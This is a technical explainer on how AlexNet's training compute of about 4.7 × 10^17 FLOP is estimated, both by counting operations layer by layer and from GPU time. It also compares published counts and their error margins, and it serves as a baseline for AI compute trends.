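# AlexNet's Training Compute and Its Use as a Baseline for AI Compute Trends

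## What training compute is and what the AlexNet paper reports

Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications in the final training run of a model. For AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012, the total was about 4.7 × 10^17 operations, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, a unit researchers often use. Training took two graphics processors (GPUs) five to six days, or 10 to 12 GPU-days. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The name AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, came later.

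AlexNet's training compute is tiny beside that of current systems, but people still quote it as a baseline for measuring growth. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2018 blog post *AI and compute*, which put AlexNet at the start of a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs. OpenAI chose compute because it is "unusually quantifiable", while algorithms and data, which also drive progress in AI, are hard to measure. It also thought that the compute used to train a single model, rather than chip speed or data centre size, was most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, still tracks training compute. According to its *Trends in AI* dashboard, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

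### Operations, speeds and totals

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The plural is also FLOP, and it measures an amount of work. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. A chip that runs at 10^12 FLOP/s for ten seconds performs 10^13 FLOP. Readers easily confuse the two units because many authors write "FLOPS" for both. In its AlexNet calculation, OpenAI uses PF for the speed of one GPU (1.58 × 10^-3 PF) and, a line later, for the total work of the training run (500 PF).

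Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiply-adds. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, a number that training adjusts, and adds the product to a running sum. Each multiply-add counts as 2 FLOP, one for the multiplication and one for the addition, so a neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 2,000 FLOP. Some software for counting operations treats a multiply-add as one FLOP, so its totals are half as large. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* favors the 2-FLOP rule because chip makers count that way when they rate the peak speed of their products.

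Training repeats the same steps for each example. In the forward pass, the network turns an example, here a photograph, into an answer. In the backward pass, the computer starts from the error in that answer and works back through the layers to find how each weight should change. Each layer requires two calculations in the backward pass, one for its weights and one for its inputs, which is used to continue the backward pass in the layer below. Each calculation is about as large as the layer's share of the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. A network with a million connections needs about 2 million FLOP for the forward pass and 4 million for the backward pass, or 6 million in total. The total is three times the forward pass, which is the source of the factor of 3 in most compute estimates.

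The factor is slightly too high, because the first layer has no earlier layer to pass gradients to. In measurements on a small network in Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio*, the backward pass took as many FLOP as the forward pass in the first layer and twice as many in the others. Estimators also tend to ignore the weight update, since it happens only once per batch of examples. For AlexNet, the update adds less than a thousandth to the total, because the paper's update rule takes about 6 FLOP for each of 60 million weights, once for every 128 images.

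An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With 500 examples and 10 epochs, training consists of 5,000 pairs of forward and backward passes. At 6 million FLOP per pair, the million-connection network above takes 3 × 10^10 FLOP to train.

Totals for real systems are far larger, so people use bigger units. A petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP, and AlexNet's training took about 470 of them. Our World in Data uses this unit in its chart *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*. A petaflop/s-day is the work done by a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI likened it to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time. AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP equals about 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, which a machine of that speed would finish in 470 seconds, just under eight minutes. OpenAI and Epoch AI also give the unit a rounded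 value of 10^20 FLOP, which makes AlexNet's total 0.0047 petaflop/s-days.

A GPU-day is one GPU running for one day, however many operations it performs, so two GPUs running for five and a half days use 11 GPU-days. Converting GPU-days into FLOP also requires the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, which is the share of that peak the training program achieves. A GPU with a peak of 10^12 FLOP/s that performs 3 × 10^11 operations each second has a utilisation of 0.3. Chips fall short of their peak largely because they wait for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the rulebook for the organisation's database, lists 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs spread over many chips.

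### Doubling time and the fitted line

If training compute doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year. OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months means 3.53 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of about 11.5. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) reports a doubling time of 5.7 months for models published between 2012 and 2022, which means 2.11 doublings a year, or a factor of about 4.3. The difference compounds, so over five years compute grows about 200,000-fold at OpenAI's rate and about 1,500-fold at the slower one.

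Analysts get such numbers from a log-linear fit. Steady exponential growth makes a curve on an ordinary graph, but it makes a straight line if the vertical axis shows the logarithm of compute, so that every equal step upwards is another factor of ten. The analyst plots each system's compute on that axis against its publication date and finds the straight line that passes closest to the points:

log10(compute) = a + b × (time in years)

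The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) by which compute grows each year. The doubling time in months is 12 × log10(2) / b, or about 3.6 / b. A slope of 1 gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, close to OpenAI's result, and a slope of about 0.63 gives 5.7 months.

The points at either end of the period have the most effect on the slope of a fitted trend line, and AlexNet is at one end of OpenAI's chart. For example, if three systems appeared a year apart and took 10^17, 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP, the slope would be 1 order of magnitude per year and the doubling time 3.6 months. If the first system had instead taken about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, the slope would drop to 0.75 and the doubling time would rise to 4.8 months. The same correction to the middle system would raise the whole line without changing its slope. In a larger sample each point matters less, but those near the ends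 still affect the slope more than those near the middle.

### The 2012 paper

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million labelled photographs, and its annual competition used a subset with roughly 1.2 million training images. For this competition, Krizhevsky and colleagues built a network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position. Each neuron in a fully connected layer takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. The network has 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

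AlexNet's parameter count is a poor guide to its compute because the convolutional layers use each weight many times per image. If each parameter were used in only one multiply-add, a forward pass would need 60 million multiply-adds. OpenAI counted from the layer sizes and used a figure of 750 million.

Krizhevsky and colleagues trained the network for "roughly 90 cycles" through the 1.2 million images, or about 108 million forward and backward passes. Training took between five and six days on two NVIDIA GTX 580 GPUs with 3 GB of memory each.

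Some details in the paper could mislead anyone estimating AlexNet's training compute. To keep the network from memorising its training images, Krizhevsky and colleagues cut random 224 × 224 pixel patches out of larger pictures and mirrored some of them, which they say enlarged the training set 2,048-fold. A compute estimate should not include that factor, because the 90 epochs are passes through the original 1.2 million images. Krizhevsky and colleagues also used dropout, which switched off a random half of the neurons in two of the fully connected layers for each example. This roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, but the 90 epochs already include the extra steps. The abstract on the conference website differs from the one in the paper and lists 1.3 million images and 500,000 neurons. An estimate based on 1.3 million images would be about 8% higher.

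The network was too large for the 3 GB of memory on one GTX 580, so Krizhevsky and colleagues used two, putting half of the filters on each card and letting the cards exchange data only at certain layers. The third convolutional layer and the fully connected layers take input from both cards. Filters in the second, fourth and fifth convolutional layers take input only from the part of the previous layer on their own card.

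This arrangement was meant to limit traffic between the cards, but it also reduced the arithmetic. A filter in the second layer covers 5 × 5 positions across 48 input channels, so each application takes 1,200 multiply-adds. In an undivided network it would cover 96 channels and take 2,400. Counting the operations of an undivided AlexNet with the same number of filters therefore overstates what the 2012 run performed.

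Krizhevsky and colleagues compared the split network with a single-GPU network that had half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers. The split network trained slightly faster, and its top-5 error (the share of images for which the right label is not among the network's five best guesses) was 1.2 percentage points lower. The researchers wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by GPU memory and the training time they were willing to tolerate. AlexNet's compute therefore reflects what two GPUs could do in less than a week, and is probably not a good measure of the most compute anyone could have used for a training run in 2012.

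The paper does not give an operation count for one image or for the whole run. It also omits the speed of the GPUs and the utilisation achieved, and its figures for epochs and days are approximate. Every compute figure for AlexNet is therefore a later estimate, including the 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP at the head of this section, which OpenAI calculated six years after the competition. That figure covers one network, but the winning entry, which had a top-5 error of 15.3%, averaged the predictions of seven. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two to three. A factor of three in either direction gives a range of about 1.6 × 10^17 to 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, so the second digit of 4.7 is not very meaningful.

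The AlexNet paper gives enough information to estimate training compute in two ways. Readers can count the operations directly from the layer sizes, the number of images and the number of epochs, or estimate them from hardware time, using the type of GPU and the length of the run.

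## Counting AlexNet's operations layer by layer

The direct count starts with the forward pass for a single image. AlexNet's eight layers with weights account for almost all of the arithmetic, so the method is to count the multiply-adds in each layer, then scale the total to the whole training run.

### The rule for each kind of layer

The window of input that a convolutional filter covers has depth as well as height and width, because the input is a stack of grids called channels. A photograph has three channels (red, green and blue). Later layers receive one channel from each filter in the layer before, unless the design restricts them to some of those filters. Each filter performs one multiply-add for every number in the window, at every position, so:

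multiply-adds = output positions × filters × (filter height × filter width × input channels)

In a fully connected layer, each neuron uses every input once:

multiply-adds = inputs × neurons

*Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (Sze, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses one formula for both convolutional and fully connected layers. It treats a fully connected layer as a convolutional layer whose filters are as large as the whole input, so each filter has only one position.

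Doubling AlexNet's multiply-adds converts them exactly to FLOP. A filter in the first layer has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 inputs, so it performs 363 multiplications. Summing the products takes 362 additions, and adding the bias, a constant learned along with the filter's weights, takes one more. *Network Sketching* (2017) also lists equal numbers of additions and multiplications for every AlexNet layer.

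### The first layer and the size of the input

AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in 3 color channels, which gives 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights per filter. The filters move across the image four pixels at a time. The number of positions along one side is (image width − filter width) / step + 1, which for an image 227 pixels wide is (227 − 11) / 4 + 1 = 55. Each filter is applied at 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions, so the layer performs 3,025 × 96 × 363 = 105,415,200 multiply-adds.

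However, the 2012 paper gives the input as 224 × 224 pixels, for which the formula gives an impossible 54.25 positions. Sze and colleagues use 227, as does the comparison table in *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018). *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) keeps 224 and still lists a 55 × 55 output, which is possible if the software adds a border of zeros around the image.

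The choice between 55 and 54 matters somewhat, because the size of the first grid determines the size of the later ones. AlexNet's pooling layers slide a 3 × 3 window across the grid two steps at a time and keep only the largest value at each position. They shrink a grid of 55 to 27, then 13, then 6. A grid of 54 would shrink to 26, 12 and 5 (rounding down), and the whole forward pass would take 643 million multiply-adds, 11% fewer than with 55.

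The neuron counts that Krizhevsky and colleagues printed under their diagram fit a first-layer grid of 55 × 55 and rule out 54 × 54. The second layer has 186,624 neurons (27 × 27 × 256), the third and fourth have 64,896 each (13 × 13 × 384), and the fifth has 43,264 (13 × 13 × 256).

The paper lists 253,440 neurons for the first layer, but 55 × 55 × 96 is 290,400. The paper's figure equals 55 × 48 × 96, so someone may have replaced one of the 55s with 48, the number of filters on each GPU. The network has about 659,000 neurons in total if the first layer has 290,400, and about 622,000 if it has 253,440. The paper's rounded total of 650,000 is closer to 659,000.

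### All eight layers

The first fully connected layer takes the output of the last pooling layer, a 6 × 6 grid with 256 channels, or 9,216 numbers. It has 4,096 neurons, so it performs 9,216 × 4,096 = 37,748,736 multiply-adds. The same two rules give the rest of the table.

| Layer | Output positions | Filters or neurons | Inputs to each | Weights | Multiply-adds (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
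| 1, convolutional | 55 × 55 | 96 | 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 | 34,848 | 105.4 |
| 2, convolutional | 27 × 27 | 256 | 5 × 5 × 48 = 1,200 | 307,200 | 223.9 |
| 3, convolutional | 13 × 13 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 | 884,736 | 149.5 |
| 4, convolutional | 13 × 13 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 | 663,552 | 112.1 |
| 5, convolutional | 13 × 13 | 256 | 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 | 442,368 | 74.8 |
| 6, fully connected | 1 | 4,096 | 9,216 | 37,748,736 | 37.7 |
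| 7, fully connected | 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 16.8 |
| 8, fully connected | 1 | 1,000 | 4,096 | 4,096,000 | 4.1 |
| Total | | | | 60,954,656 | 724.4 |

The convolutional layers hold 4% of the weights but account for 92% of the arithmetic. Each weight in the first layer is used in 3,025 multiply-adds per image, compared with one for each weight in a fully connected layer. The sixth layer, which is fully connected, holds 62% of the weights but accounts for only 5% of the multiply-adds.

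The number of operations in a convolutional layer depends on its output size before pooling. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* lists the second convolutional layer's output as 13 × 13, its size after pooling, but the 448 million FLOP it lists for that layer match only the 27 × 27 grid of positions where the filters are applied.

Several published counts agree with the table. Adding the 10,568 biases to the weights gives 60,965,224 parameters, the number in *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*. Sze and colleagues give 724 million multiply-adds per image. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Tran and colleagues, 2015) lists FLOP for each layer (211, 448, 299, 224, 150, 75, 34 and 8 million), which are twice the multiply-adds in the table, apart from rounding.

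This agreement confirms only the arithmetic, because every count uses the same rules and layer sizes. Nobody in this group measured how many operations the two GPUs executed in 2012. Epoch AI warns that low-level software can change the calculation, making the true number differ from the theoretical one.

The table also leaves out some small steps. AlexNet rescales the outputs of its first two layers according to the activity of neighbouring channels. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* puts this step at about 12 million FLOP after the first layer, under 1% of the forward pass, and the first pooling layer at about 0.3 million. Setting negative outputs to zero takes roughly one operation per neuron, or about 0.7 million.

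Dropout could lower the count if the hardware skipped the dropped neurons, but by at most about 5%, since dropout affects only the fully connected layers. Epoch AI points out that software typically implements dropout by multiplying a neuron's output by zero, so the arithmetic still happens and the count hardly changes.

### From one image to the whole run

One forward pass takes 724.4 million multiply-adds, or 1.449 billion FLOP at 2 FLOP per multiply-add. Multiplying by 3 to include the backward pass gives 4.35 billion FLOP per training image. One epoch of 1.2 million images takes 5.2 × 10^15 FLOP, and 90 epochs take 4.69 × 10^17.

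The per-image count is exact for the layer sizes used, but the numbers of images and epochs are rounded. If the run had lasted 85 epochs, which is consistent with "roughly 90", the total would be 4.43 × 10^17.

#### Why the factor is 3

The source of the factor of 3 is easiest to see in the seventh layer, which has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons. The forward pass uses each of the layer's 16.8 million weights in one multiply-add. The backward pass starts with one error value per neuron, which measures how the network's error would change if that neuron's output changed.

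To find how to adjust each weight, the computer multiplies the weight's input by the error value at its output and adds the product to a running total for the batch. This takes one multiply-add per weight, or 16.8 million for the layer. To find the error values for the layer below, the computer takes each of the 4,096 inputs, multiplies every neuron's error value by the weight connecting that neuron to the input, and sums the products. This takes another 16.8 million. Including the forward pass, the layer performs 50.3 million multiply-adds per training image, three times as many as in the forward pass alone.

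The same argument applies to convolutional layers, where each multiply-add in the forward pass has one counterpart in each of the two backward calculations. *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) gives the same breakdown and factor of 3 for these layers.

Backpropagation can skip computing error values for the first layer's inputs, because they are pixels. This saves 105.4 million of the 2,173 million multiply-adds per training image, or about 5%. Training then takes 2.85 times as much compute as the forward pass instead of 3 times, and the total falls from 4.69 × 10^17 to 4.47 × 10^17 FLOP. The saving is fairly large for AlexNet because the first layer accounts for 15% of the forward pass. The 2012 paper does not mention whether its code skipped this step.

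Measurements support the factor, although less firmly than the derivation does. Epoch AI tested software that counts operations and found that many packages were correct for the forward pass, but its preferred tool overcounted some operations in the backward pass and undercounted others. After correcting these errors, it judged it "very likely" that the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass in its setup. The appendices to Epoch AI's estimation guide still use a factor of 3.5, apparently left over from an earlier draft, which would make AlexNet's total 5.5 × 10^17 operations.

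#### OpenAI's version of the sum

OpenAI calculated AlexNet's training compute as 1.2 million images × 90 epochs × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 = 470 petaFLOP, but those factors multiply to 486 petaFLOP. A total of 470 petaFLOP would require 0.725 billion multiply-adds per image, which is almost exactly the total in the table above. OpenAI's figure of 0.0054 petaflop/s-days also matches 470 petaFLOP, since 486 would be 0.0056.

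The figures 486 and 0.725 come from redoing OpenAI's multiplication and do not appear in its post. OpenAI most likely calculated with about 0.724 billion and rounded it to 0.75 billion in the post. Han and colleagues list AlexNet's total as 1.5 billion FLOP, half of which is 0.75 billion, so OpenAI may have taken the rounded figure from there or from a similar table. The discrepancy is 3.5%, well within OpenAI's margin of error.

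### Why other counts differ

Other figures for AlexNet differ by far more than 3.5%. The next table shows the result of each counting method for one forward pass and for the whole training run. All the training totals use the factor of 3 and 108 million training images.

| What is counted | Forward pass (billion FLOP) | Training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The 2012 network, split between two GPUs | 1.45 | 4.69 × 10^17 |
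| The same, with each multiply-add as 1 FLOP | 0.72 | 2.35 × 10^17 |
| The same, with the FLOP doubled a second time | 2.90 | 9.39 × 10^17 |
| An undivided network with the same filters | 2.27 | 7.36 × 10^17 |
| A later single-column version with fewer filters | 1.43 | 4.63 × 10^17 |
| Wikipedia's earlier figure | about 4 | about 1.3 × 10^18 |

#### Multiply-adds and FLOP

The most common error is confusing multiply-adds with FLOP. Sze and colleagues' 724 million multiply-adds and Han and colleagues' 1.5 billion FLOP are about the same amount of computation, because each multiply-add counts as two FLOP. Treating the first figure as FLOP gives half the correct total, and doubling the second as if it counted multiply-adds gives twice the correct total, so the resulting estimates can differ by a factor of four.

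Labels don't reliably show which unit an author means. OpenAI writes "0.75 GFLOPS" for its AlexNet figure and then multiplies by 2 for "add-multiply", so its GFLOPS are billions of multiply-adds. In Han and colleagues' table, "FLOP" already includes the doubling. The safest check is to calculate the count for one layer. A figure of about 105 million for the first layer means the source counts multiply-adds, while about 211 million means it counts additions and multiplications separately.

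#### The split between the GPUs

Without the split between the GPUs, the second, fourth and fifth layers would each need twice as many multiply-adds:

- The second layer would go from 223.9 to 447.9 million.
- The fourth layer would go from 112.1 to 224.3 million.
- The fifth layer would go from 74.8 to 149.5 million.

Counting the network as undivided would give a total of 1,135 million operations, 57% more than the 2012 network performed. This mistake is hard to spot from the parameter count, because the undivided network has only 2.3% more weights.

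The undivided version is easy to find. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), for example, drops the split because current GPUs have enough memory for the whole network, and notes that its version differs from the one in the original paper.

*Omnivore* (Hadjis, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) also seems to use a count for the undivided network. It gives 1.6 trillion FLOP for AlexNet's convolutional layers and 80 billion for its fully connected layers. The first number fits a training step on 256 images, the batch size the paper gives as an example. For that batch, the undivided network's convolutional layers need 1.65 trillion FLOP, or 1.60 trillion if the software skips computing error values for the input pixels. The split network's convolutional layers need only 1.02 trillion. The fully connected layers fit less well, since they need 90 billion FLOP rather than 80 billion.

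#### Single-column versions and Wikipedia

In a March 2026 copy, Wikipedia's article *AlexNet* gives about 1.43 billion FLOP for a forward pass, citing calflops, a program that counts a network's operations. This is close to the 1.45 billion for the 2012 network, but it probably describes a single-column version. *Deep Expander Networks* (2017) lists a single-column AlexNet with 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256 filters in its convolutional layers. On the same grid sizes, that network needs 714 million multiply-adds, or 1.43 billion FLOP. It has fewer filters than the original in three layers, but each filter takes input from all the channels of the previous layer, and the two differences nearly cancel.

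An earlier version of the Wikipedia article gave about 4 billion FLOP per forward pass. AlexNet's forward pass takes less than that, even without the split. The figure is close to the 4.35 billion FLOP for a forward and backward pass together, so an editor may have mistakenly used the compute for training on one image. Multiplying it by 3 to include the backward pass would give about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP for the run, nearly three times the correct total.

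#### A misprinted formula

Epoch AI's current rulebook incorrectly gives the formula for convolutional layers as 2 × H² × W² × C × D / S², where H and W are the height and width of the input, C is the number of channels, D the number of filters and S the step. This includes the area of the input twice and leaves out the size of the filter, which could produce much larger errors than the correct shortcut in the table of Epoch AI's estimation guide. That shortcut approximates the number of output positions by dividing the area of the input by the square of the step. For AlexNet's first layer, it gives 219 million FLOP instead of 211 million, about 4% too many.

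The misprinted formula gives 91 billion FLOP for AlexNet's first layer, about 430 times the correct count. A worked example in the guide applies the formula to a layer with sixteen 5 × 5 filters and a 400 × 400 input and gets about 10^12 FLOP, while the correct rule gives 1.6 × 10^8. AlexNet's published total of 470 petaFLOP agrees with the layer-by-layer count, so it does not depend on the misprint.

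## Estimating the same figure from GPU time

The second method ignores the network's layers and uses only the hardware and the length of the run:

training compute = number of GPUs × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Estimators use GPU time when a paper gives too little detail about the network to count its operations. OpenAI counted operations for most of the systems in its 2018 analysis, relied on GPU time for "a significant minority", and used both methods where it could, as a check.

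For AlexNet's run of five to six days on two GTX 580s, OpenAI used 5.5 days, a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s per card and a utilisation of 0.33:

2 × (1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × (5.5 × 86,400 s) × 0.33 = 4.96 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI rounded this to 500 petaFLOP, about 6% more than its count of 470.

### Which input matters most

The number of GPUs is certain, and the peak speed is nearly certain. NVIDIA calculates a card's peak by multiplying the number of cores by their clock rate and by two, because each core can do a multiplication and an addition in one step. OpenAI uses 1.54 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the same card elsewhere in its post, but using that figure here would lower the estimate by only 2.5%.

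A card's peak speed also depends on how many bits it uses per number. Epoch AI lists typical speeds for GPUs used in 2012 papers: 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers and 1.98 × 10^11 FLOP/s for 64-bit numbers. At the 64-bit speed, two cards could have performed at most 1.9 × 10^17 FLOP in 5.5 days, well below the layer-by-layer count. The run must therefore have used 32-bit numbers for most of its arithmetic.

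That leaves training time and utilisation. The table shows the estimate, in units of 10^17 FLOP, for different values of each.

| Training time | Utilisation 0.2 | Utilisation 0.33 | Utilisation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 5.5 days | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 6 days | 3.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 |

Using five or six days instead of 5.5 changes the result by 9%. Raising the utilisation from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies it by 2.5, so most of the error comes from utilisation.

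Utilisation can fall outside the range of 0.2 to 0.5. Epoch AI measured 0.3 to 0.75 on convolutional networks running on single GPUs. It suggests a default of 0.4 for networks other than large language models, which would give 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP for AlexNet. It also cites a subjective estimate of 0.1 for teams that don't "optimize hard", which would give 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP. Because utilisation is hard to guess, Epoch AI prefers counting operations whenever a paper gives enough detail.

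### Turning the method round

At full speed, the two GTX 580s could have performed 1.50 × 10^18 FLOP in 5.5 days. The layer count, which starts from 724 million multiply-adds per image, gives 4.69 × 10^17 FLOP, or 31% of that. The share is 34% if training took five days and 29% if it took six. Over 5.5 days, each card would have averaged about 4.9 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and the pair would have processed 227 images a second.

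The implied 31% is close to the 33% that OpenAI assumed, but this confirms the layer count less strongly than it seems to. OpenAI's 33% is a rule of thumb based on its "own experience", and nobody measured it on the 2012 run. If OpenAI had used Epoch AI's default of 40%, the two estimates would have differed by 28%, but the layer count would have been just as accurate. The agreement mostly shows that 33% was a good guess for this run.

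The hardware does set a firm upper limit, though, since no program can exceed the peak speed. This makes it possible to test the wrong counts that circulate for AlexNet:

- Wikipedia's earlier figure, about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP for the run, would have required a utilisation of 86%, and Epoch AI considers anything above 75% very unlikely even on a single GPU.
- Counting the network as if it were undivided gives 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP, or 49% of peak, which is plausible.
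- Treating multiply-adds as single operations gives 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP, or 16% of peak, which is also plausible for poorly optimised software.

GPU time can therefore reveal an error of a factor of three or more in a count, but it can't reliably reveal an error of a factor of two. The layer sizes are better evidence for checking the smaller error.

### Measured speeds of AlexNet

A measured speed for AlexNet on a GTX 580 would replace the guess about utilisation, but there doesn't seem to be a published one. The nearest timing is in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), which introduced dropout. Its ImageNet network took roughly four days to train on one GTX 580 with dropout and two days without. That network was not AlexNet, so its training time doesn't establish AlexNet's utilisation.

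The AlexNet paper suggests that the two cards lost little speed by working as a pair. A smaller network, trained on a single GPU for comparison, took slightly longer to train than the split one. By the layer-counting rules, the smaller network needs about 392 million multiply-adds per image, while each card in the pair handled about 362 million. If both networks trained for the same number of epochs, each card in the pair ran at no less than 92% of the single card's speed. The loss was probably small because traffic between the cards was limited. The CPU also prepared the next batch of images while the GPUs worked on the current one.

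Timings on later cards are more informative. Krizhevsky (2014), in *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, trained a single-column version of AlexNet for exactly 90 epochs on one NVIDIA K20 in 98.05 hours. He reports that this version has 2.4% fewer connections than the original, so the run took about 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP. Using OpenAI's figure of 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the K20's peak speed, this gives a utilisation of 37%.

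Krizhevsky's footnote lists 384 filters in the fourth layer, which would make the compute about 16% higher than the original network's and raise the utilisation to 44%. The 384 is probably a misprint, because he also writes that the network has only 0.2% more parameters than the original, which fits 256 filters.

Other groups' software was much slower. In *Multi-GPU Training of ConvNets* (2013), Yadan, Adams and colleagues trained a network with AlexNet's structure for 100 epochs on one NVIDIA Titan in 10.5 days. Krizhevsky cites another group whose program needed 256.8 hours on a K20X. Both cards have a higher peak speed than the K20, so dividing each program's speed by the K20's peak gives an upper limit on utilisation.

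| Run | Images per second | FLOP/s per GPU | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, two GTX 580s (inferred) | 227 | 4.9 × 10^11 | 31% |
| Krizhevsky, one K20 | 306 | 1.3 × 10^12 | 37% |
| Yadan and colleagues, one Titan | 132 | 5.7 × 10^11 | below 17% |
| Other group, one K20X | 117 | 5.1 × 10^11 | below 15% |

Almost the same network reached from under 15% to 37% of peak on a single GPU, depending largely on the software. Assuming a utilization rate of 0.33 for the K20X run would have given a GPU-time estimate more than twice the true figure. Krizhevsky wrote fast GPU code, and the 2012 paper calls its implementation "highly-optimized", so about 31% of peak on the GTX 580s is believable.

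Utilisation also tends to fall as GPUs are added. Yadan and colleagues split the network across two GPUs as AlexNet did, which cut the training time from 10.5 to 6.6 days. That is a speed-up of 1.6 rather than 2, so each GPU ran about 20% slower than it had alone. Krizhevsky's method gave a speed-up of 1.95 on two K20s but only 6.25 on eight. Utilisation fell from 37% on one GPU to about 29% on eight.

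### The other pairs OpenAI published

OpenAI gives both estimates for four more systems:

- Seq2Seq, a translation network from 2014
- VGG, an image-recognition network from the same year
- DeepSpeech2, a speech recogniser from 2015
- Neural Architecture Search, a 2016 project that trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design

Some of the printed results don't match the inputs beside them, so the table also shows the gap after redoing the multiplication. A gap of 1.11 means the larger estimate is 1.11 times the smaller one. The last column shows the utilisation at which the two methods would agree, using the recalculated results except where noted.

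| System | Operation count (petaFLOP) | GPU time (petaFLOP) | Gap as printed | Gap with sums redone | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 7,300 | 8,100 | 1.11 | 1.40 | 46% (30% from the printed count) |
| VGG | 8,524 | 10,000 | 1.17 | 1.02 | 32% |
| DeepSpeech2 | 26,000 | 21,000 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 61% |
| Neural Architecture Search | 1,900,000 | 2,800,000 | 1.47 | 1.40 | 24% |

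For Seq2Seq, OpenAI's inputs for the operation count (652 million words, 0.38 billion multiply-adds per word and 7.5 epochs) give about 11,100 petaFLOP, not the 7,300 in its post. Either an input or the result is wrong, and it is unclear from the post which. At 11,100 petaFLOP, the operation count is 40% above the GPU-time estimate instead of 10% below it.

The VGG discrepancy probably arose because OpenAI calculated with 17.5 days of training but wrote 15. Fifteen days gives 8,700 petaFLOP. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the VGG paper, reports a training time of two to three weeks on four Titan Black GPUs. The midpoint, 17.5 days, gives about 10,200 petaFLOP, which matches OpenAI's rounded result. The gap would then be about a factor of 1.2.

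DeepSpeech2 is the only one of the four for which OpenAI assumed a utilisation of 0.50 instead of 0.33. OpenAI departed from its usual value where it had "more specific information", and it may well have had some here, since Dario Amodei co-wrote both the DeepSpeech2 paper and the 2018 post. At 0.33, the GPU-time estimate would have been about 13,700 petaFLOP, and the gap would have grown to a factor of 1.9.

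OpenAI's two published estimates differ most for Neural Architecture Search. Epoch AI's figure of 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP (2.2 million petaFLOP) falls between them.

Across these systems, the implied utilisation ranges from 24% to 61%. Assuming a fixed value of 0.33 gives the right order of magnitude for all of them, but the method's error is normally larger than the 6% seen for AlexNet. OpenAI warns that GPU time "can easily be off by a factor of 2", and Epoch AI found that the two methods differed by a factor of up to 1.7 on the few models it compared.

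### Error margins and confidence labels

OpenAI aimed for estimates correct within a factor of two to three with both methods, but it doesn't attach a probability to that range. For the pre-2012 systems it added later, it aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

Sevilla and colleagues built the uncertainty into their trend fits with a bootstrap, repeating the fit 1,000 times on randomly varied data to see how much the result changed. Each time, they also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between 1/2 and 2, drawn log-uniformly so that it was as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it. They chose a factor of two because it matched the differences they had found between the two estimation methods. For AlexNet, this gives a range of 2.3 × 10^17 to 9.4 × 10^17 FLOP.

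The bootstrap treats the errors as independent, so it can't represent a mistake that many estimates share, such as assuming too high a utilisation for a whole generation of GPUs.

Epoch AI gives each record in its database one of three labels and interprets them as 90% intervals, so about one record in ten should fall outside its range. Applied to 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, the labels mean:

| Label | Margin | Range for AlexNet (FLOP) |
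|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | 1.6 × 10^17 to 1.4 × 10^18 |
| Likely | factor of 10 | 4.7 × 10^16 to 4.7 × 10^18 |
| Speculative | factor of about 31 | 1.5 × 10^16 to 1.5 × 10^19 |

Epoch AI's "Confident" label has a margin of a factor of 3, which is wider than the margin in Sevilla and colleagues' bootstrap. In the bootstrap, 90% of the random numbers they drew would change an estimate by a factor of less than 1.9.

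Two GTX 580s running at full speed for six days could have performed at most 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP, about 3.5 times the layer-by-layer count of operations. This limit rules out the upper end of the two wider ranges.

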